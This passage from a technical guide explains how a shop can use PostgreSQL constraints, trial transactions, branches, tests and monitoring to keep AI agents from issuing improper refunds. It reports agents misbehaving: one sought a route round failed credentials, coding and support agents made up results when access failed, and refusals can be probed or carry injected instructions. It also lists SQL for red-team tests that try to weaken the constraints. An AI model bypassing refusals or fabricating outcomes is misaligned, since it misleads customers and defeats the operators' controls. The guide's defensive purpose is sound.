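These results probably overstate how well the method would work in a real shop, because each task had its own policies, based on the user's request, while a shop has to write its rules in advance to suit every customer. The comparison of the three replies is less affected, since all three used the same rules.

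### Rules to read, trial runs and witnesses

Kalumin and Deshpande propose that databases give agents constraints in a form that programs can read, a way to test a transaction without committing it, and a "witness" (the conflicting values) with each rejection. They have not built or tested this part of their design.

PostgreSQL already offers some information about the rules. Its catalog holds the constraints and can also hold a comment explaining each constraint or trigger in plain language. The agent should use this information to plan, and leave enforcement to the database. When Kalumin and Deshpande put the rules in the prompt, the models' SQL for adding one person grew from an average of 16 words to 153.

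A trial run is an ordinary transaction that ends with a rollback:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT request_refund(74, 'R-21');
SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE;
ROLLBACK;
```

The third line runs any checks that would otherwise wait until commit. A handler should send all four lines together, because the trial locks the order until it ends. The real attempt can still fail after a successful trial, since another agent may refund the same order in between. A rollback also can't undo anything a trigger does outside the database.

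PostgreSQL provides a simple witness for some rules. For a duplicate request, it reports the detail `Key (request_no)=(R-17) already exists.`, and for an overlapping booking, it reports both time ranges. For the refund limit, a useful witness would list the refunds that make up the 60, so that the agent could see whether one of them already covers the return.

### Trying changes on a branch

A trial transaction suits one refund, but redesigning a table or correcting thousands of rows may take several attempts with tests in between. For these larger changes, an agent can use a database branch, which is a separate, writable version of a database that starts from an existing state and shares the unchanged data with it.

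*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds loyalty tiers for customers. It adds a tier column on one branch and fills it in on a second. Tests show that almost every customer is in the lowest tier, so the agent goes back to the first branch and tries new thresholds on a third. When the tests pass, it merges the third branch into the main database and deletes the others.

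Neon creates a branch by marking a position in the database's log of changes and sharing the unchanged pages. Xata shares disk blocks instead, beneath ordinary PostgreSQL. Dolt stores data in a tree that makes versions easy to compare and merge. In the tests, Neon read data at almost full speed but took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated.

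No product handled all the workloads at scale. Ang and colleagues describe a 1,000-step search in *Agentic Data Environments*. Neon completed 3% of it before reaching its branch limit, and Dolt's PostgreSQL version completed 17% in two hours. Newer designs are faster. *Git4Data* (2026) reports running four of the benchmark's workloads up to 18.5 times as fast as Dolt, on about 47 million rows. For an agent that tests a few migrations a day, any of these speeds may be acceptable.

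The benchmark assumes that nobody else is using the database. In the shop, other agents keep issuing refunds while one works on a branch, so an order with 40 left to refund on the branch may have nothing left in the main database. The final change must still pass the main database's constraints, whether the agent reruns its statements or the product merges the data. The branch also contains copies of pending payouts, so the payment worker must never connect to it.

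### Messages that reveal too much

A detailed refusal can expose data that the agent isn't allowed to read. PostgreSQL normally leaves that data out of the "Failing row contains" line. But `keep_refund_total` runs with its owner's permissions, so the default message can include the entire order row. The replacement message fixes this because it contains only the figures its author chose.

Shortening the message doesn't remove the risk, because an agent that can choose the amount and make unlimited trial runs can find the remaining balance from acceptances and refusals alone. If it halves the range each time, it needs at most seven tries on an order of 100.

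The message should reveal only what the caller may already see. The shop's agent can read its own customer's orders and refunds, so "40 left to refund" reveals nothing new. For a rule that involves other customers, the message should give only a reference number, and the witness should go in a log that staff can read. Limiting failed attempts slows guessing. Messages should also leave out free text from the data, such as a customer's note, because it could contain instructions to the agent. Woo and colleagues raise this danger for their own notes, which repeat a tool's error text in the user's part of the conversation.

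### Agents that try another route

A refused agent may look for a way round the refusal, as the PocketOS agent did when its credentials failed. A clear message could help it do so, since "paid 100" shows which number it would need to change. Hiding the reason gives little protection, because the agent can read the schema. The shop has to use permissions to close the other routes, as described earlier, so that the same rule applies to a second attempt.

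The message can still make misbehavior less likely by giving the agent a legitimate next step. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent tasks that required data from a service that refused access. Without a note on what to do, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and made up a result in the other 5. With a note saying that retrying wouldn't help and that it should tell the user, it reported the problem in all 12 runs, after a single request each time. The test covered two models and six tasks, so the result is encouraging but far from a guarantee.

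An agent can also respond to a refusal by inventing an answer, which no database permission can prevent. *When the Database Fails* (2026) tested small models that answered customers while their database was failing. Structured recovery instructions cut made-up answers by 42% to 50%, but 6% to 37% of answers were still made up. The handler should therefore return a plain status such as "refused, nothing saved", and code should check any promise of money against the payouts table before the customer sees it. After three refusals on the same order, the handler can stop accepting requests for it and pass the conversation to Maria.

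## Adding constraints to a live system and testing them

Several of the constraints so far were written for an empty refunds table. Suppose instead that the shop has traded for eight years and has 1.9 million refunds, and that employees, scripts and an agent write to the table all day. The shop can't pause these writes for long while it cleans up the data, and nobody has a full list of the rules.

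### Finding rules that exist only in code

Developers often discover a missing constraint only after bad data has caused trouble. *Protecting Data Integrity of Web Applications with Database Constraints* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) studied the schema history of five popular web applications, three of them online shops. It found 143 constraints that developers had added later than the columns they applied to, 117 of them because of a data problem. Developers took 19 months on average to discover that a constraint was missing.

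Thirty of the problems had detailed reports. In 22 of them, the application had no check, and in four it had a check on only some code paths. The shop software Oscar, for example, checked for duplicate email addresses when customers signed up but not when they changed their email. In the last four, the application had every check it needed but bad data still got in, probably through simultaneous requests.

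The researchers then built CFinder, a program that looks for code that makes sense only if some rule holds:

| What the code does | Rule it implies |
|---|---|
| Adds a product to a wish list only if the list doesn't have it yet | A wish list contains each product once |
| Fetches an order by number, with a call that fails if it finds two | Order numbers are unique |
| Uses a value without checking whether it is missing | The column is NOT NULL |
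| Stores a voucher's ID with a discount | The discount refers to an existing voucher |

CFinder searches the code for seven such patterns, traces each match to a table and its columns, and filters out of its results the constraints that the database already has. The rest are candidates for new constraints.

The researchers ran CFinder on eight Python applications, including one from a company with millions of users, and it reported 210 missing constraints. Two graduate students spent about 40 hours checking the 158 from open-source applications and judged 124 of them (78%) to be real. They reported 92 constraints to developers, who had confirmed 75 by the time of publication. The other 17 were rejected or still under investigation. CFinder would also have found 93 of the 117 constraints that developers had added after data problems.

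Some developers welcomed the reports, including the team behind Zulip, a chat program, which searched its own code for similar gaps. Others hesitated. One team feared that filling in missing values would take too long on large tables, and another believed its current code would never create an invalid record. That belief is harder to defend when an agent can bypass the code by writing its own SQL.

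CFinder finds only required values, unique values and references between tables. It could find rule 2 if the refund handler searched for the request number before saving, but it would miss the limit on total refunds. Validations declared in application code are another source of rules. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Application Data Constraints to Optimize Database-Backed Web Applications*, extracted 4,039 rules from the code of 14 applications, and the databases had few of them. Somebody still has to find the remaining rules by reading the agent's prompt, the tool descriptions and the staff manual.

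Stored data alone is a poor source of rules. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which over 95% of the uniqueness rules that fitted the data were accidental. The data is more useful for testing candidate rules from other sources.

### Counting the rows that break a tighter rule

The shop has always let staff approve refunds of up to 50 without a return record:

```sql
CONSTRAINT large_refund_has_return
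    CHECK (status = 'draft' OR amount <= 50 OR return_no IS NOT NULL)
```

Now that an agent requests most refunds, the shop wants a return record behind every approved one. A developer tries to add the stricter constraint in one step. PostgreSQL rejects it because some row violates it, without giving the number of such rows. A query can count them:

```sql
SELECT status, count(*)
FROM refunds
WHERE (status = 'draft' OR return_no IS NOT NULL) IS FALSE
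GROUP BY status;
```

The query copies the new condition and adds `IS FALSE`, because a CHECK rejects a row only if its condition is false. It finds 4,200 refunds, of which 4,188 are paid and 12 are approved. Staff sort them into three groups:

| Refunds | What staff find | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2,900 paid | Exactly one unused return matches the order and amount | Fill in the return number |
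| 1,288 paid | They are older than the warehouse's return records | Keep them and mark them as exceptions |
| 12 approved | The payment worker hasn't sent the money yet | Hold the payments and check each claim |

Giving the 1,288 refunds a made-up return number would be quicker, but it would replace missing data with false data. Kevin Grittner, a PostgreSQL developer, gave a stronger example in reply to Tiikkaja (2013), in *ALTER TABLE lock level*. Some court records violate newer constraints and may do so for decades. The courts can't delete them, and an administrator who entered bogus values to satisfy a constraint would be committing a felony.

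### Raising alerts before rejecting writes

The count covers old rows but doesn't show which current writers would break the rule. Kalumin and Deshpande propose a constraint governor that would test new rules on live writes before enforcing them. It would take candidate rules from the schema, or from a program that mines code, queries or data, and at first only raise alerts when a write broke one. If the evidence supported the rule, the governor would promote it to blocking, and it could later demote, revise or drop it. The same rule could block writes on one branch of a database and only raise alerts on another.

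The governor has been designed but not implemented. Kalumin and Deshpande leave open how to judge the evidence for promotion, what to do about rows that already break a rule, and how to keep the overhead of a trial in proportion to the chance that the rule is right.

The shop can run a simple trial with a trigger that records violations and lets them through:

```sql
CREATE TABLE rule_alerts (
    rule        text NOT NULL,
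    refund_no   bigint NOT NULL,
    written_by  text NOT NULL DEFAULT session_user,
    seen_at     timestamptz NOT NULL DEFAULT now()
);

CREATE FUNCTION note_missing_return() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = public, pg_temp AS $$
BEGIN
    INSERT INTO rule_alerts (rule, refund_no)
    VALUES ('refund_has_return', NEW.refund_no);
    RETURN NULL;
END
$$;

CREATE TRIGGER refund_has_return_trial
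    AFTER INSERT OR UPDATE ON refunds FOR EACH ROW
    WHEN (NEW.status <> 'draft' AND NEW.return_no IS NULL)
    EXECUTE FUNCTION note_missing_return();
```

Suppose a month's trial produces 31 alerts. The count alone does not show whether a faulty script or a faulty rule caused them. An import script that drops return numbers caused 27, so the script needs fixing. The other four are refunds for parcels the courier lost on the way back, an exception nobody had written down. The shop decides that warehouse staff will record a lost parcel as a return.

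A month without alerts is only moderate evidence. If 3,000 approvals produce no alerts, the true alert rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. The trial should also last long enough to include rare jobs, such as the year-end import.

### Adding the constraint in two steps

The first step applies the rule to new writes only:

```sql
SET lock_timeout = '2s';
ALTER TABLE refunds
    ADD COLUMN predates_returns boolean,
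    ADD CONSTRAINT refund_has_return CHECK (
        status = 'draft' OR return_no IS NOT NULL
        OR predates_returns IS TRUE) NOT VALID;
```

The new column marks the 1,288 exceptions. Because of `IS TRUE`, a missing value doesn't exempt a refund. No account that creates or approves refunds should have permission to set this column.

From this point, no new violations can get in, and staff can correct the old ones at their own pace. They should start with refunds that people still edit, because PostgreSQL rechecks a CHECK constraint whenever somebody updates a row. Even a change to an unrelated column fails if the row already breaks the rule.

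The second step checks the existing rows and removes the older, weaker constraint:

```sql
ALTER TABLE refunds VALIDATE CONSTRAINT refund_has_return;
ALTER TABLE refunds DROP CONSTRAINT large_refund_has_return;
```

If one bad refund remains, the validation fails and staff can repeat it after another correction.

The two steps keep the table available because they need different locks. The table follows PostgreSQL's manual:

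| Command | Lock on the refunds table | Effect on other users |
|---|---|---|
| Add a CHECK in one step | ACCESS EXCLUSIVE during the whole scan | They can't read or write |
| Add a CHECK as NOT VALID | ACCESS EXCLUSIVE for a moment | They wait briefly |
| Add a foreign key as NOT VALID | SHARE ROW EXCLUSIVE for a moment, also on the other table | They can read, but writes wait briefly |
| Validate either one | SHARE UPDATE EXCLUSIVE during the scan | They can read and write |
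| Drop a CHECK | ACCESS EXCLUSIVE for a moment | They wait briefly |

Even a momentary lock can cause a long delay. If an agent has read the refunds table and left its transaction open, the ALTER TABLE waits for that transaction, and every later query on the table waits behind the ALTER TABLE. The `lock_timeout` setting makes the command fail after waiting two seconds, so the developer can try again later.

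NOT VALID works for CHECK constraints and foreign keys, and since version 18 for NOT NULL too, as *Waiting for PostgreSQL 18* (2025) reports. It doesn't work for UNIQUE. For that, the shop can build the index while writes continue and then turn it into a constraint:

```sql
CREATE UNIQUE INDEX CONCURRENTLY refunds_request_no
    ON refunds (request_no);
ALTER TABLE refunds ADD CONSTRAINT one_refund_per_request
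    UNIQUE USING INDEX refunds_request_no;
```

A unique index can't be built if duplicates exist. If two old refunds share a request number because the shop actually paid twice, both rows should stay. A unique index covering only refund numbers above a cutoff would then stop new refunds from sharing a request number with each other, but not with an old refund. An exclusion constraint can't be built while writes continue, or added first and checked against old rows later, so adding one to a large table needs a maintenance window.

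A trigger added by itself would leave all earlier refunds out of the running total for rule 4. The simplest safe method is to run one transaction at a quiet hour that blocks writes to both tables, fills in the totals, and then creates the trigger and the constraint. If some orders are already over the limit, the constraint has to start as NOT VALID, and updates to those orders will fail until staff resolve them.

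### Withdrawing a constraint that proves wrong

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle in December and tells customers to throw it away. The warehouse records no returns, so the `refund_has_return` constraint blocks hundreds of justified refunds.

The table's owner can drop the constraint, which takes a moment. Dropping a UNIQUE constraint also removes its index, so some queries may become slow. In version 19 the owner can instead switch off a CHECK but keep its definition:

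```sql
ALTER TABLE refunds
    ALTER CONSTRAINT refund_has_return NOT ENFORCED;
```

Switching enforcement back on is slower. According to *Add support for altering CHECK constraint enforceability* (Dunstan, 2026), PostgreSQL then scans the whole table and blocks other users during the scan. The command fails if any refund broke the rule while enforcement was off. On a large table, it is better to drop the constraint and add it again in two steps.

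Here the shop can avoid a period without any rule by adding a looser constraint that also accepts a recall number and dropping the strict one in the same transaction. Validation will succeed because every refund that satisfied the strict constraint also satisfies the looser one. The shop should decide in advance which employees may drop a constraint and have them record the reason, since employees facing a queue of angry customers will be strongly tempted to drop one and forget about it.

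### Keeping two copies in agreement

If the refund handler also checks a rule, the shop has two copies of it. The agent's prompt or the tool's description often contains a third. The Rails applications described earlier showed how easily such copies become inconsistent.

For simple rules, a build script can generate the other copies from the database. This query prints every constraint on the table as SQL:

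```sql
SELECT conname, pg_get_constraintdef(oid)
FROM pg_constraint
WHERE conrelid = 'refunds'::regclass;
```

A script can turn required columns, allowed statuses and simple limits into the tool's input description. The shop can also keep the query's output with its code and stop a release if the output has changed but nobody has reviewed the handler. It can search for missing constraints at the same time, since CFinder took less than 150 seconds for each application.

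Rules such as the refund limit are hard to translate, so the build should test the handler's copy and the database's copy with the same cases, especially those on either side of a limit. If an order has 40 left to refund, both copies should accept a refund of 40 and refuse one of 41. The test of the database's copy has to send the write without going through the handler. Any difference in the results should stop the release. If the handler's copy is stricter, the shop should also check the live data urgently, because other writers may already have broken the rule.

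### A test plan

The tests need a copy of the database that has the same constraints, roles and permissions as the live one but cannot reach the payment provider.

| Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Attempt each forbidden write through every write path, using the agent's own role wherever the agent can use the path | The database refuses every one and stores nothing. Permitted writes still succeed. |
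| Run conflicting writes at the same time | The stored data never breaks the rule, and one of two competing refunds succeeds. |
| Remove one check from the application | The database still refuses the write, and the agent learns that it failed. |
| Try to weaken the constraints as the agent | Every attempt fails with error 42501, insufficient privilege. |
| Drop a constraint on the copy and repeat the first test | The first test now fails. |

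**Forbidden writes.** The shop has 42 combinations of write path and rule to try, and some writes will fail for reasons other than the constraint. For example, if the agent's role can't insert refunds directly, PostgreSQL rejects an insert above the limit for lack of permission before it checks the constraint. The shop should repeat the write under a role that may insert refunds, such as the one for imports, and confirm that the error names the expected constraint. The last test in the table guards against the same mistake by checking whether a test still passes without the constraint.

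**Simultaneous writes.** Sending many requests and hoping that two collide is unreliable. A tester can force the collision with two sessions and an order of 10,000 cents:

1. Session A starts a transaction and refunds 6,000.
2. Session B tries to refund 6,000 and should have to wait.
3. Session A commits, and session B should get an error from `refunded_within_paid`.

The tester then repeats the steps with A rolling back, when B should succeed, and with B at Repeatable Read, when B's retry should fail. After that, a few dozen sessions can send random refunds for ten minutes. This query should find nothing afterwards:

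```sql
SELECT o.order_no
FROM orders o LEFT JOIN refunds r ON r.order_no = o.order_no
GROUP BY o.order_no
HAVING o.refunded <> coalesce(sum(r.amount), 0)
    OR coalesce(sum(r.amount), 0) > o.amount_paid;
```

It adds up the refunds again, so it can also catch a mistake in the trigger that keeps the running total.

One test removes a check from the application to see whether the database still enforces the rule. Lin and colleagues did this with their factory's capacity rule. In the shop, a developer removes the limit from the refund handler and asks the agent for a refund of 41 on an order with 40 left to refund. The test fails if the database stores the refund or if the agent tells the customer that the money is coming.

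**The agent's permissions.** The tester logs in as `refund_agent` and tries each of these separately:

```sql
SET ROLE shop_owner;
ALTER TABLE refunds DROP CONSTRAINT refund_has_return;
ALTER TABLE refunds DISABLE TRIGGER refund_total;
SET session_replication_role = replica;
UPDATE orders SET refunded = 0 WHERE order_no = 1001;
TRUNCATE refunds;
```

The shop can also give a capable agent an hour to try to get an excessive refund through on the copy. If the agent succeeds, it has found a write path that nobody listed, but a failure proves little, as Codd warned about attempts to bypass constraints.

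The first four tests should run again after every migration, new tool or change of permissions.

### Signs to watch in operation

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The refusal rate for one constraint rises | A new model, prompt or script, or a rule that no longer fits the business |
| Refusals fall to zero | Better writers, or a constraint that somebody has switched off |
| The database refuses writes that the handler should have caught | An outdated handler, or a writer that skips it |
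| The agent's role gets permission errors | The agent is trying another route |
| Serialization failures and lock waits increase | Too many writers are changing the same orders |
| The query that adds up refunds finds an order | Somebody has bypassed the limit, or the running total is wrong |

If the last sign appears, the shop should stop the agent's writes until someone finds the cause. For the others, it should count refusals per 1,000 attempts, separately for each constraint and each role. Suppose the refund limit normally blocks 4 requests in 1,000, and the figure rises to 30 on the day the shop changes models. The data is still safe, but the new model is probably misreading returns, and some of its mistakes will be small enough to stay within the limit.

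As with quarantined refunds, a trigger can't save a record of a refusal. The handler can log refusals, but it misses those from scripts that connect directly to the database, so PostgreSQL's server log is the better source for tracking refusals.

A daily job can look for constraints and triggers that are no longer fully in force:

```sql
SELECT conrelid::regclass AS table_name, conname AS rule
FROM pg_constraint
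WHERE NOT conenforced OR NOT convalidated
UNION ALL
SELECT tgrelid::regclass, tgname
FROM pg_trigger
WHERE tgenabled NOT IN ('O', 'A');
```

This can't find a dropped constraint, so the job should also compare the constraints in the catalog with a saved list. It can then attempt one forbidden refund, in a transaction that it always rolls back, and raise an alarm if PostgreSQL accepts the refund.
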